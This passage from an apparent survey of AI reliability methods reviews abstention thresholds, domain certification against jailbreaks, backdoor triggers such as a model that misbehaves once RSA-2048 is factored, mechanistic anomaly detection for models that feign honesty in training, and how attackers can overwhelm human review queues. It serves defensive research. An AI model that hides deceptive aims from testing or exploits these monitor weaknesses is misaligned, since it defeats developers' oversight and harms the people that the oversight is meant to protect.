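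The test design may also partly explain the strongest results. The harmful texts came from each benchmark, but the safe ones always came from the researchers' own collection of instructions and questions. OffensEval consists of tweets, so a detector that recognised tweets would score well without recognising abuse. T3 did much worse on most of the benchmarks whose harmful prompts are also instructions. The same problem affects its consistent results in 14 languages, because a detector that flagged all non-English text would also separate toxic foreign text from safe English text. The MOOD results for Swahili show that this can happen.

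Two of T3's four measures have another weakness, because they define "near" by the distance from a new prompt to its closest neighbours among the other new prompts. In a batch of a hundred similar attacks, these distances are short, so the area that counts as near each attack is small and probably contains no safe prompt. When a single attack arrives among ordinary prompts, the area is larger and more likely to contain a safe prompt, which makes the attack look more normal. A detection rate measured on batches of attacks may therefore overstate how often these measures detect an attack that arrives alone.

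T3 failed when safe and harmful text overlapped. On pairs of preferred and rejected replies from the HH-RLHF dataset, neither T3 nor any other method did much better than guessing. Some preferred replies contain long lists of profanities, and the two replies in a pair can differ by a single word. By contrast, T3 detected harmful requests disguised as a student's questions with an AUROC of 0.98. Ganguly and colleagues conclude that the method depends on carefully selecting the safe examples, and suggest combining it with a model that reasons about intent in borderline cases.

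### Certified thresholds on shifted tasks

Neither study guarantees a bound on the error rate. Such a guarantee is easier to give when the model chooses from a short list of answers, such as when software sends a customer's message to one of several departments, because the developer can then count errors and certify a confidence threshold. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied how reliable certified thresholds remain when the task changes.

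Their system scores each answer by its estimated probability of being wrong. The basic version uses the highest option probability, the gap between the top two, the spread of the probabilities and the number of options. The researchers trained this score on familiar tasks and two shifted ones, then certified a threshold with Learn then Test, the fixed-order procedure described earlier. The certificate limits the error rate among answered inputs to 10%, with 90% confidence.

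They tested two sizes of Qwen3 on nine shifted datasets, with three training runs each, for 27 tests per model. Some datasets had new subjects or a different mix of correct answers, while others had reordered, reworded or extra options. The table shows how many tests exceeded the 10% limit and the average share of inputs that each system answered.

| Abstention rule | 0.6B model: tests over the limit | 0.6B model: answered | 4B model: tests over the limit | 4B model: answered |
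|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability, certified threshold | 15 | 43.4% | 5 | 55.5% |
| Conformal sets | 14 | 53.6% | 9 | 73.8% |
| Learned score, certified threshold | 5 | 37.9% | 3 | 55.8% |
| Full system with routing | 4 | 33.3% | 6 | 60.1% |

The learned score probably did better because the same highest probability means different things in different tasks. A highest probability of 60% is weak evidence when there are two options but fairly strong evidence when there are 77.

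Three to five failures in 27 tests understates the failure rate among tests in which the system answers anything, because a test in which it answers nothing counts as a success. For comparison, a certificate with 90% confidence would allow an average of 2.7 failures even without a shift. In stream tests with the first training run, the learned score led both models to abstain on every input from two of the hardest datasets, one of banking questions and one of financial tweets. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, the smaller model answered 18% of the questions and got 27% of those wrong, while the larger one answered 67% and got 16% of those wrong.

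With a 5% limit, the full system had no failures with either model, but this meant even less because it answered none of the shifted inputs with the smaller model and 1.4% with the larger one. In most runs, the calibration data were not good enough to certify any threshold at that level.

### Why routing by drift made little difference

The full system uses a novelty detector to choose a threshold for each input. Inputs near the familiar data get the threshold certified on familiar tasks. Inputs far from it get the stricter of that threshold and the one certified on the two shifted tasks used for calibration. This should make the system more cautious whenever it detects novelty.

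The threshold certified on the shifted tasks was often no stricter than the familiar one, so sending an input down the cautious route changed nothing. This happened in every run with a 5% limit and in some runs with a 10% limit. At 10%, the full system failed four tests with the smaller model and six with the larger one, the same as when the score was used with only the familiar threshold.

The detector's measure, distance from the familiar data, was also only weakly related to error. It ranked wrong answers above right ones with an AUROC of 0.54 for the smaller model and 0.50 for the larger one. Some unfamiliar inputs were easy, and the models got some familiar-looking exam questions wrong with high confidence. The detector measured only the text of the question, so it never flagged an input as unfamiliar when the researchers changed only the list of options.

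Applying the stricter threshold to every input worked better, with three failures for the smaller model and two for the larger, but it lowered the larger model's answer rate from 60.1% to 52.7%. Saeed and colleagues found this rule only after analysing the results, so they treat it as unconfirmed until it is tested on new data.

Learn then Test offers no guarantee for shifts that are absent from the calibration data, because it requires the calibration and deployment inputs for each kind of task to be exchangeable, and a new kind of task has no labelled examples to calibrate on. The confidence score can be badly wrong on such a task. On the banking questions and the financial tweets, the smaller model was wrong 30% to 60% of the time even on the 5% of answers in which it was most confident. No threshold that let through a useful share of the answers on those tasks could have kept the error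 rate below 10%.

Monitoring the stream helped more than routing single inputs. After the inputs changed to MMLU questions, the system raised an alarm and applied the stricter threshold to all later inputs. The share of streams over the limit fell from 98% to 44% for the smaller model, but only from 100% to 84% for the larger one.

### Questions without a right answer

The simplest test of abstention is to ask a question that the system can't answer correctly. Saeed and colleagues made such questions by deleting the correct option from multiple-choice items. The learned score with a certified threshold abstained on 36% of these items with the smaller model but only 17% with the larger one. The full system abstained on about 40% with both models, although the larger model's rate varied from 14% to 72% between training runs.

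A confidence threshold is poorly suited to this problem because the model can be confident in a wrong option that looks better than the others. Giving the model an explicit way to decline seems to help. In another test, half of the customer requests belonged to none of the 15 listed categories, but the list also included "none of the above". Without extra training, the smaller model chose correctly for 68% of requests and the larger one for 87%. The two tests use different questions, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the extra option.

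Conformal methods can also serve as abstention rules. In the version compared above, the model answers only if the prediction set contains a single option. The models answered more inputs under this rule than under the others, but on average 24.5% of the smaller model's answers and 12.1% of the larger model's were wrong. Distribution shift may explain only some of these errors, because single-option sets can be wrong more often than the average set even on familiar inputs, as in the earlier drug discovery example.

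A scientific claim can be true and still lack support in the available evidence. Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, split each claim into conditions that must hold for it to be true. A separate model estimates how strongly each sentence of evidence supports or contradicts each condition. The system combines these estimates into an answer and abstains if its confidence is too low. In tests of six language models on two collections of scientific claims and questions, accuracy differed only modestly between models, but abstaining on low-confidence answers substantially reduced the error rate.

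The system's confidence score can be high even when evidence for an essential condition is missing. For each condition, the system subtracts the strongest contradiction from the strongest support, then uses the largest absolute difference as its confidence in the whole answer. Suppose a treatment works only if two conditions hold. The evidence clearly supports the first, with a difference of 0.95, but doesn't address the second, with a difference of 0.05. The confidence is then 0.95. On the medical questions, one supported condition is enough for a "yes" if the evidence contradicts none, so the system would confidently answer "yes" without evidence for the second condition. Using the smallest absolute difference instead would make it abstain.

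Whether a model abstains also depends on the wording of the prompt. Abdaljalil and colleagues describe work by Wen and colleagues, who removed or replaced the background text in science questions and recorded when models declined to answer. The results varied considerably with the model, the type of question and the wording of the prompt. A model's abstention rate may therefore change when a developer rewrites the prompt.

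### Bounding a reply for every prompt

All these methods can fail on a prompt designed to defeat them. *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren et al., 2025) presents a narrower guarantee that holds for every possible prompt. It applies to a system with a limited subject, such as a chatbot for medical questions, and caps the probability of any given off-topic reply.

The method needs a second, much smaller language model, called the guide, which has trained only on text about the permitted subject. Let $L(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the main model gives reply $y$ to prompt $x$, and $G(y)$ the probability that the guide gives the same text without the prompt. For a limit $k$ and at most $T$ attempts, the system works as follows:

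1. The main model generates a reply $y$ of $N$ tokens to the prompt $x$.
2. The system returns the reply if $\log_2 \frac{L(y\mid x)}{G(y)} \le kN$.
3. Otherwise it discards the reply and tries again. After $T$ rejected replies, it abstains.

The bound follows from the acceptance rule. If a reply fails the test in step 2, the system never returns it in response to that prompt. If the reply passes, then rearranging the test gives $L(y\mid x) \le 2^{kN}G(y)$, which limits the probability that the main model generates it in any one attempt. There are at most $T$ attempts, so the whole system $M$ satisfies

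$$M(y\mid x) \;\le\; T\,2^{kN}\,G(y) \quad\text{for every prompt } x .$$

The right-hand side doesn't contain the prompt, because the guide never receives it. A jailbreak can change the main model's probabilities but not the bound.

Suppose a medical chatbot makes one attempt, and $k$ is set so that the main model's probability may be up to five times the guide's per token ($2^k=5$). An attacker wants a particular 20-token reply about tax fraud, and the guide gives each of its tokens a probability of 1%. The bound is

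$$5^{20}\times 0.01^{20} = 0.05^{20} \approx 10^{-26}.$$

A jailbreak that raises the main model's probability to 50% per token doesn't help the attacker, because the ratio to the guide's probability is then 50 per token and the system rejects the reply. For the system to accept the reply, the prompt would have to make the main model give the reply's tokens at most 5% each on average, and the main model would then almost never produce it. A medical reply whose tokens have a probability of 60% under the main model and 30% under the guide has a ratio of 2 per token, so it passes. The bound for that reply is above 1, so it doesn't restrict the reply.

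Emde and colleagues tested the method on Shakespeare, computer science news and medical questions. With a limit that rejected 10% of on-topic texts, 95% of the off-topic test texts had a bound below $10^{-10}$ in all three cases. For medical questions, the main model had 8 billion parameters and the guide had 184 million. Keeping the bound below $10^{-5}$ for every off-topic reply in the test set required rejecting 15% of on-topic replies. The system was also scored on a medical benchmark, where a question counted only if the main model answered it correctly and the filter accepted the correct explanation. The score fell from 73.4% to 66.7% with the $10^{-5}$ bound, and to 47.7% with a bound of $10^{-10}$.

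### What the bound leaves open

The bound covers each off-topic reply separately, and an attacker may be satisfied with any of a huge number of them. Emde and colleagues call the total over all of them intractable. Adding up the bounds for the 20-token replies in the example shows how demanding a useful total would be:

$$P(\text{any off-topic reply of 20 tokens}) \;\le\; 5^{20}\times G(\text{all such replies}).$$

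Since $5^{20}$ is about $10^{14}$, the guide's total probability for these replies would have to be below about $10^{-16}$ to keep the left-hand side under 1%. A probability that small can't be verified by sampling from the guide.

The same problem affects an example in the paper. Emde and colleagues recommend a bound of about $10^{-9}$ for a company that handles ten requests a second and tolerates one off-topic reply from a test set per year. At about 300 million requests a year, that bound allows each reply in the test set to occur about 0.3 times a year, so a test set of 1,000 replies would allow about 300 off-topic replies a year. The bound also doesn't cover replies outside the test set.

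Ignoring the prompt makes the bound robust, but it prevents the guide from evaluating a reply in context. Emde and colleagues give the example of a tax chatbot that answers "Once a year" to a question about filing returns. The guide would also accept that reply if the question were how often someone should shower. Training the main model to repeat the subject of the question in its reply would reduce this problem.

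The certificate can keep a medical chatbot from explaining tax fraud, but it doesn't prevent harmful medical replies, such as advice to take a fatal dose. A small guide trained on medical text may give similar probabilities to "take 10 mg" and "take 100 mg", because both are typical medical sentences. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that their guides probably can't distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings.

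## Models that fail only on rare triggers

A model can meet a statistical guarantee on its whole reference distribution and still do something disastrous on one input that testing never produces. This particularly worries alignment researchers, because a model with hidden aims would have reason to behave well whenever its developers might be testing it. Someone could also plant such a trigger. Security researchers call this a backdoor.

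### A trigger nobody can compute in advance

The forum post *some thoughts about deceptive mesaoptimization* imagines a model that misbehaves once someone has factored RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is the product of two secret primes. Current methods can't find the primes, but anyone who had them could check them by multiplying. Suppose the model behaves well unless its input contains both primes. Even a tester who understands the model completely can't produce an input that makes it misbehave. If someone publishes the primes years later, they will appear in ordinary inputs and trigger the misbehavior.

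The methods in earlier sections would mostly fail here, for different reasons:

- **Certified error rates.** A billion error-free tests show with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most about three in a billion. That is true of this model, and one trigger is still enough for a disaster.
- **Confidence scores.** The model can be as confident about its response to the trigger as about any other response.
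- **Novelty scores on the input.** Each prime has about 309 digits and looks like any other random number of that length. If familiar inputs include encryption keys, the trigger looks ordinary. If they contain no long numbers, the detector flags the trigger, but also every other long number.
- **Monitoring a stream or a batch.** A single input barely affects a stream monitor, and Rejectron tolerates a small share of errors in each batch.

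The model's internal computation changes when the trigger arrives, because the comparison with RSA-2048 succeeds only on this input. Testers might exploit this before deployment if they can make limited changes to the model's internals, as the post suggests. They could force the comparison to succeed and watch what the model does, without knowing the primes. This assumes that a small change can't just as easily make a harmless model misbehave.

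### Limiting action on inputs that were rare in training

Jessica Taylor's *Conservative classifiers* (2016), on the Alignment Forum, deals with inputs that are much likelier in deployment than in training. Let $c(x)$ be the unknown cost of acting on the classifier's answer to input $x$, scaled so that the average cost on training inputs is at most 1. Aborting, for instance by asking a person, costs $k$. The system uses the classifier on $x$ with probability

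$$\pi(x)=\min\left\{1,\; d\,\frac{p_{\text{train}}(x)}{p_{\text{test}}(x)}\right\},$$

where $p_{\text{test}}$ is the system's own prediction of what the next input will be and $d$ is a limit that the maker chooses. The rule ensures that $p_{\text{test}}(x)\,\pi(x)\le d\,p_{\text{train}}(x)$ for every input, so the expected cost of using the classifier is

$$\sum_x p_{\text{test}}(x)\,\pi(x)\,c(x)\;\le\; d\sum_x p_{\text{train}}(x)\,c(x)\;\le\; d .$$

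Adding the cost of aborting gives the worst-case bound

$$d+k\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}\left[\max\left\{0,\;1-d\,\frac{p_{\text{train}}(X)}{p_{\text{test}}(X)}\right\}\right].$$

The maker picks the $d$ that minimises this bound. A more permissive rule would break the limit $d$, because all the training loss might come from the one input on which the system acts too often.

Suppose one input makes up a millionth of the training distribution but 1% of deployment. If all the training loss comes from that input, using the classifier on it incurs a loss of up to 1,000,000. A system that always answers would then have an expected loss of at most 10,000 per deployment input. With $d=1$, the system answers only one in 10,000 of these inputs, so the expected loss falls to at most $0.01\times0.0001\times1{,}000{,}000=1$. If each abort incurs a loss of 10, the aborted inputs add about 0.1.

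The bound requires the average training cost to be at most 1, though the maker doesn't need to know which inputs are dangerous. Testing can't establish that the average is this low when costs have no upper limit. If one training input in a trillion has a cost of $10^{15}$, the average is at least 1,000, yet a million tests would almost certainly miss every such input.

The bound also requires an accurate prediction of deployment inputs. Before anyone factors RSA-2048, the system would rate its prime factors as no more likely to appear than any other long numbers, so it would answer the trigger. Once the factors are public, a good predictor would predict that they will appear, and the system would almost always abort. This would not protect against someone who had factored the number in secret.

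Taylor lists further problems. If inputs carry timestamps, every deployment input has a later one than any training input, so the system would reject almost everything. The system also acts on every input that could occur in training with some probability, however suspicious the input is. Taylor's analysis also relies on the assumptions that losses add up across inputs and that the system's decisions don't affect which inputs come next. Taylor suggests partial remedies, which are planning for the worst of several predictors, asking people about classes of inputs the system expects to see, and using evidence that the classifier works on more than one distribution.

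### Flagging unusual reasons

Mechanistic anomaly detection flags an output when the model produces it for different reasons than it does on trusted data, even if the input looks ordinary. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of alignment, proposed the method in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022). "ELK" stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows when its visible outputs could mislead people.

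ARC's main example is an AI that predicts what security cameras will show in a vault that holds a diamond. In the trusted data, the diamond appears on camera because it is there. Light reflects off the same stable object from one frame to the next, and the model bases its predictions on this. If a thief replaces the diamond with a perfect-looking fake between two frames, the model predicts the same images, but for a different reason.

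For its detection rule, ARC assumes that researchers can split the model's behaviour into separate reasons and measure how often each one applies on trusted data. They don't know which reasons are bad, but they have curated the data so that bad reasons account for less than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of cases. Any set of reasons that explains at least $1-\varepsilon$ of the trusted cases is "plausibly good". The detector flags a new output if at least one plausibly good set fails to explain it.

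Suppose the diamond appears safe in the trusted data for three reasons. In 90% of cases nobody tries to steal it, in 9.9% a guard stops a thief, and in 0.1% a faulty camera repeats an old frame. With $\varepsilon=0.2\%$, the first two reasons form a plausibly good set, because they explain 99.9% of cases. The detector therefore flags any new case that depends on a repeated frame. It doesn't flag cases that depend on the guard, because the other two reasons explain only 90.1% of cases.

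The rule can raise many false alarms when a behaviour has many causes. If 1,000 harmless reasons each explain 0.1% of cases, the detector can leave out whichever one applies to the current input, so it flags everything. ARC gives a similar example with a billion reasons and considers the problem manageable because researchers could make $\varepsilon$ smaller. They would then have to rule out bad reasons in the trusted data more thoroughly.

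The same method might catch a model that is honest during training only because dishonesty would get it shut down or retrained, and that later lies to gain power. In ARC's account, the model's answers depend on its beliefs during training and on its strategy once it starts lying. A detector that registers this change could trigger a shutdown, and developers could then retrain the model on the flagged input. ARC acknowledges that this would not be enough if a temporary shutdown could cause a catastrophe, or if nobody could judge the flagged behaviour.

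However, a model could be honest in training and treacherous in deployment for the same underlying reason, namely that both serve its long-term aim. Whether the detector flags the betrayal depends on how finely it distinguishes between the model's reasons, and nobody has shown how to choose that level of detail.

### Good behaviour for unusual reasons

A useful AI will sometimes do the right thing in a new way. If the trusted data contains no attempts to steal the diamond, the detector may flag the AI's first successful defence as readily as it flags tampering with the cameras. A commenter on Paul Christiano's forum copy of the proposal argued that in the typical important case, people want an AI to act for unusual reasons.

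ARC has three replies. First, an AI could still do things no human could devise, as long as the diamond appears on camera for the normal reason. Second, when the aim is to catch deception, it may be acceptable to flag every unfamiliar situation and have people check it. The third reply, which ARC prefers, is to use several sensors. Suppose the vault has a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. After an ordinary day or a successful defence, both give good readings because the diamond is safe. After tampering, the two readings have different causes. A detector could look for the earliest point where the causes of the two readings meet, and flag cases where they don't meet at the diamond.

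This might still go wrong if a thief also attacks the sensors. If an AI honestly defends the camera and the plate separately, the two good readings would have partly separate causes.

All these replies depend on a definition of "reason" that doesn't yet exist. A researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) writes in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) that nobody has turned mechanistic anomaly detection into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that ARC has mostly set it aside for now. ARC is concentrating on the earlier step of explaining why models perform well. *Returning to ARC* (2026), by ARC's executive director, still names detecting misalignment as the purpose of those explanations.

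### Experiments on "quirky" models

Experiments so far use simpler statistics as a stand-in for reasons. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained two language models to answer questions correctly if the prompt contained one of 16 names, such as Alice, and to use a faulty rule of thumb if it contained one of 16 other names, such as Bob.

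The researchers fitted detectors to the models' internal activity on easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. They then tested whether the detectors could separate Alice-like from Bob-like prompts on hard questions with new names. The extra names matter because a detector could succeed in an earlier version, which had only one name of each kind, by recognising "Alice". With more names, detection got worse or stayed the same on every task but one.

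The table shows AUROCs for four tasks. The best detector for each task was selected using the test data, so its AUROC is biased upward.

| Task | Mistral 7B: average | Mistral 7B: best | Llama 3.1 8B: average | Llama 3.1 8B: best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |

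Detection was excellent on arithmetic and often near chance elsewhere. Llama's low scores on several tasks are weak evidence about the detectors because it had not properly learned the faulty rule there. But Llama did learn both behaviours on the population and sentiment tasks, and detection still failed. On the population task, the mix of correct answers changed completely between easy and hard questions, an unintended shift that could have impaired detection.

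Mahalanobis distance, fitted to trusted data alone, averaged an AUROC of 0.82 for Mistral and 0.74 for Llama across tasks. If scores were normally distributed with equal spread, a detector that flagged 5% of normal prompts would miss about 65% of anomalous ones with Mistral and 77% with Llama. Giving detectors unlabelled test data raised the best average to 0.94 for Mistral and 0.79 for Llama, but that help isn't available when a trigger appears only once.

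Combining detectors may not add much. Scores based on the models' activity were almost perfectly correlated, so they tended to fail on the same tasks. Scores based on how parts of the network affected the answer were less correlated with them, but a simple combination did no better. Johnston and colleagues conclude that such detectors may be useful when stakes are low but not yet when they are high. Their test is easier than the RSA-2048 case in one respect, because a whole category of names triggered the faulty rule rather than a single input.

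### A formal game against backdoors

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, ask when a defender can recognise a trigger on arrival. ARC expects this to be much easier than finding the trigger in advance. A defender who receives the RSA-2048 primes, for example, can run the model and watch the comparison succeed. The game has four steps:

1. The attacker chooses an input distribution $D$ and a function $f$ from a class $\mathcal F$. Every function in the class labels inputs 0 or 1.
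2. Chance draws the trigger $x^*$ from $D$.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class. It must differ from $f$ on the trigger, but on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs from $D$.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input from $D$, or $f^*$ with the trigger, each with probability one half. The defender can read the complete function and must decide which case it is.

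A class is $\varepsilon$-defendable with confidence $1-\delta$ if some strategy wins with probability at least $1-\delta$ against every attacker, including one who knows the strategy. The trigger is drawn from $D$, so a detector that examines only the input can do no better than guess.

It is important that the attacker chooses $f$ before learning the trigger. Suppose every function in the class gives the label 1 to exactly one input. An attacker who already knew the trigger could choose an $f$ that labels the trigger 1 and an $f^*$ that labels some other random input 1, which would remove a backdoor instead of adding one. Whether the defender received $f$ or $f^*$, the input labeled 1 would be different from the one being checked, so the defender could only guess.

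With unlimited computing power, the best possible confidence is

$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\;1-\Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right),$$

where $d$ is now the class's VC dimension and $\Theta$ hides a constant factor. The defender's strategy is to relearn the function from a random sample of its own labels and predict the label of the suspicious input. A small sample rarely includes an input where $f$ and $f^*$ differ, so the prediction usually matches $f$, and on the trigger it contradicts $f^*$. The defender repeats this with new samples and flags the input if most predictions contradict the label. With a VC dimension of 10 and $\varepsilon$ of one in 100,000, the proof uses samples of about 20,000 inputs and gives a win rate of at least 99.8%.

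If $\varepsilon$ is one in ten, the attacker can use ten equally likely inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. The attacker picks random labels for $f$ and flips one label to get $f^*$. Both functions then look equally random, so the defender wins only half the time.

A finite VC dimension is therefore enough to detect sufficiently rare backdoors, although it wasn't enough to learn a novelty detector from familiar inputs alone. Backdoor detection is easier because the defender has the function itself and the attacker can't choose the trigger.

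### When the defender has limited computing power

The strategy above takes exponential time, but Christiano and colleagues show that any class an efficient algorithm can learn from examples also has an efficient defence. Some classes have an efficient defence even though no efficient algorithm can learn them, at least in a model of computation where programs have access to a shared random function.

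Small decision trees have an especially fast defence when inputs are uniformly random bit strings. The defender counts the tests the tree applies before it labels an input, and flags the input if the count is high. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input reaches a leaf 20 or more tests deep with probability at most $1000/2^{20}$, or about 0.1%. If the trigger's leaf is $a$ tests deep in the original tree $f$ and $b$ deep in the backdoored tree $f^*$, the two trees disagree on at least a fraction $2^{-(a+b)}$ of inputs. A backdoor that affects at most $2^{-40}$ of inputs therefore requires $a+b\ge40$. Since $a$ is almost always below 20, $b$ is almost always above 20, and the defender flags the trigger.

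This defence examines the mechanism that produced the answer, as mechanistic anomaly detection aims to do. But a rare trigger doesn't always leave such an obvious trace. Thomas Read found a logical formula with a backdoor that only one input triggers. Every gate in the formula receives each possible pattern of inputs at least an eighth of the time, so a defender who looks for unusual patterns at individual gates would miss the backdoor. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form exposes it.

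Christiano and colleagues prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defence exists for general circuits of polynomial size. The attacker starts with a function whose outputs look random to anyone without its secret key. The attacker then replaces the key with one that works everywhere except at the trigger, adds the wrong answer for the trigger by hand, and scrambles the code so that it reveals nothing beyond its behaviour. An efficient defender who has the trigger and the complete code can do almost no better than guess. In a 2026 preprint, Haralambiev, an independent researcher, claims a related hardness result for probes of models that represent their own harmful behaviour as good.

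### How far the analogy with deception goes

In the analogy, $f$ is a cooperative model, $f^*$ is a deceptive one, and $D$ is the training distribution. Christiano and colleagues point out that the analogy is flawed because a deceptive model's trigger depends on the architecture and the training data, so it isn't a random draw. The relearning defence may exploit this difference. Training another model is also an unsatisfying defence against deception if training produced the deception. Christiano and colleagues consider defences based on mechanisms more promising, but have few examples.

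The impossibility result may also be too pessimistic about trained models. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce that cryptographic construction, although it could produce a network that is just as hard to read in practice. Developers can also watch the model being built, which may help because a defender with the original key could easily recognise the trigger in the formal construction. In its 2026 overview, ARC therefore plans to record structures as training adds them to the network, and considers this necessary for probes that withstand an adversary. ARC acknowledges that it doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of such a structure.

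ARC would use those records to estimate how often a model will fail catastrophically, without waiting for a failure to appear in tests. The talk *Low probability estimation* reports that methods using a model's internals beat naive sampling at estimating the probability of rare outputs. The estimate still depends on which inputs developers assume the model will receive. For the RSA-2048 model, a perfect estimate based on today's inputs would be practically zero. Developers would see the risk in the estimate only if they included inputs from a future in which someone has published the primes.

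## What happens after a flag

A flag prevents harm only if whatever acts next does better than the system would have done. The combined claim assumes this in its fifth premise, that abstaining does no serious harm. The premise is usually reasonable for a biopsy classifier, because the tissue doesn't change while a scan waits for a pathologist, but a car at motorway speed can't wait. Stopping a software agent halfway through a task can also do damage, for example if it is moving a hospital's records to a new database and has deleted the old copies before finishing the new ones.

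### Safe fallbacks

A fallback is safe if it keeps the risk acceptable from the moment it takes over, whatever state the system is in then, until the danger has passed or help arrives. Stopping is a safe fallback for a car in a car park but not for one on a level crossing. The software agent has a safe fallback throughout its task if it keeps the old records until it has checked the new ones, because it can restore the old ones at any point.

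A fallback also needs time to work. A car that travels at speed $v$, reacts after $t$ seconds and brakes with deceleration $b$ needs a distance of

$$D = vt+\frac{v^2}{2b}$$

to stop. At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), with a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, this is 15 + 75 = 90 metres. If the detector flags an unfamiliar obstacle 75 metres ahead, the car still hits it at about 48 km/h. Handing control to the driver is worse, since a driver who needs five seconds to understand the situation travels 150 metres before braking. For a car, a flag that comes too late should therefore count as a miss.

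Run-time assurance builds the fallback into the control system. Engineers pair the learned controller with a simple one that they can verify by conventional methods, and a monitor decides which of them acts:

1. The learned controller proposes an action.
2. The monitor checks whether the simple controller could still keep the system safe after that action.
3. If so, the system carries out the action. Otherwise the simple controller takes over.

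If the system starts in a state from which the simple controller can keep it safe, every action the monitor allows leads to another such state. Suppose the monitor checks the car ten times a second. With an obstacle 92 metres ahead, another tenth of a second at full speed would leave only 89 metres, so the simple controller brakes now.

This guarantee covers any action the learned controller proposes, so it doesn't depend on a novelty detector's miss rate, but it does require correct assumptions about the brakes and an accurate distance to the obstacle. If a camera network measures that distance and fails to recognise an overturned lorry, the monitor will not brake for it. Run-time assurance therefore works best when the monitor has its own source of information, such as radar.

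Hodge and colleagues describe a similar "safety filter" for agents that learn by trial and error, which can change or override a planned action that seems likely to cause harm. They also note that detectors that reuse the learned model's own features are efficient, but their performance depends closely on the model they are meant to check.

The right response also depends on why an input is novel. Hodge and colleagues separate inputs outside a system's intended domain from those that are inside it but barely covered by the training data. The European vehicle from their traffic-sign example should probably stop driving itself when it encounters a Chinese sign. For a rare European sign, slowing down and saving the image for retraining may be enough.

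### The review queue

When flagged inputs go to a person, false alarms determine much of the workload. A service that receives a million familiar inputs a day and has a false-alarm rate of at most 5% sends up to 50,000 of them for review. At two minutes each, 50,000 reviews take about 1,670 hours, which would require 209 people working eight-hour shifts every day.

A stricter threshold reduces the work but misses more novel inputs. The table assumes a detector with an AUROC of 0.96 and normally distributed scores with equal spread.

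| False-alarm rate | False alarms per day | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50,000 | 20% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 44% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 73% |

A service that can afford only 1,000 reviews a day would therefore miss nearly three quarters of the novel inputs.

A harmless shift can overwhelm reviewers even if the service has planned for ordinary false alarms. Suppose its staff can review 60,000 inputs a day. In the earlier scan example, the share of flagged inputs rose from 5% to 17% when half the scans were blurred. The same increase here would produce 170,000 flags a day. After a week, the backlog would be 770,000 inputs, or almost 13 days of work. Some methods abstain far more often, such as weighted conformal prediction, which abstained on up to 76% of points under a mild shift.

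A change in a small part of the traffic can have a similar effect. The earlier guard model with Mahalanobis distance flagged 98.4% of safe conversations in Swahili. If 5% of a million safe conversations a day switched to Swahili, it would raise about 58,700 flags a day instead of 10,000.

The service then has to decide what to do with flagged inputs that nobody has time to review. If it lets the system answer them, the effective miss rate rises. Let $m$ be the detector's miss rate and $\rho$ the share of flagged inputs that reviewers reach, chosen at random. The share of novel inputs that the system answers is

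$$m+(1-m)(1-\rho).$$

With a miss rate of 20% and only 60,000 reviews for 170,000 flags, about 72% of errors go uncaught. If the service instead withholds each answer until someone reviews the input, it stays within its error budget, but users wait for days.

An attacker can cause the same overload deliberately. Getting an input flagged is usually much easier than evading the detector, because the attacker can send something bizarre. In this example, 10,000 extra flagged inputs a day, or 1% of normal traffic, use up all the spare review capacity. With 550,000 extra, reviewers reach only one flagged input in ten. If the system answers the unreviewed inputs, it answers 92% of novel inputs, and the attacker can hide a harmful input among them. If it withholds those answers, the attacker has denied service to ordinary users whose inputs were flagged by mistake.

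Reviewing the most unusual inputs first would make the attack easier, since an attacker could fill the front of the queue with noise. Limiting reviews per account would help, but only until the attacker opened more accounts. The service could also group near-identical inputs into one review, although an attacker can vary them.

### When the reviewer is wrong

The error budget so far includes no errors from deferred cases. In the hospital example, the detector flagged 875 of 10,000 scans, including 200 that the system would have got wrong. If pathologists get a share $r$ of the flagged scans wrong, they add $875r$ errors. An error rate of 5% would add about 44, raising the total from 145 to 189. At 23%, abstention would no longer reduce the number of errors.

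A reviewer's average accuracy doesn't show whether the errors are concentrated in the novel scans. A pathologist might read the 475 false alarms almost perfectly but struggle with the 400 novel scans, some of which may show tissue the pathologist has not seen either. If half of the novel scans get a wrong diagnosis, deferral again prevents no errors, even though the pathologist is right on 77% of all flagged scans.

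Some methods try to account for the reviewer's ability. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, describe earlier systems that learn how often the model and a human expert succeed, and defer when the expert is more likely to be right. This works for kinds of case that recur, but a novel input may have no earlier decisions by the model or the expert to compare. A hospital can measure a reviewer's accuracy by adding scans with known diagnoses to the queue, but only for the kinds of scan it already has.

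The timing of requests also matters to the people who receive them. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes a system by Hoque and colleagues that starts asking for help when its estimated error rises above one threshold and continues until the estimate falls below a lower one. The system asks more questions in total but interrupts the person less often.

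### Learning from a mentor

An agent that keeps learning after deployment could in principle need less help over time. Theoretical work on this idea replaces the reviewer with a mentor, who shows the agent what to do when it asks. The agent needs some outside help or prior knowledge. Suppose it faces two untried actions, one of which leads to lasting success and the other to irreversible disaster. On its own, it can't learn which is which without risking the disaster.

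Cohen and colleagues study an agent that imitates a demonstrator in an environment that never resets. The agent starts with a list of models of how the demonstrator might act, and updates their probabilities whenever it observes the demonstrator's choice. At each step, it does the following:

1. It selects the most probable models.
2. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it.
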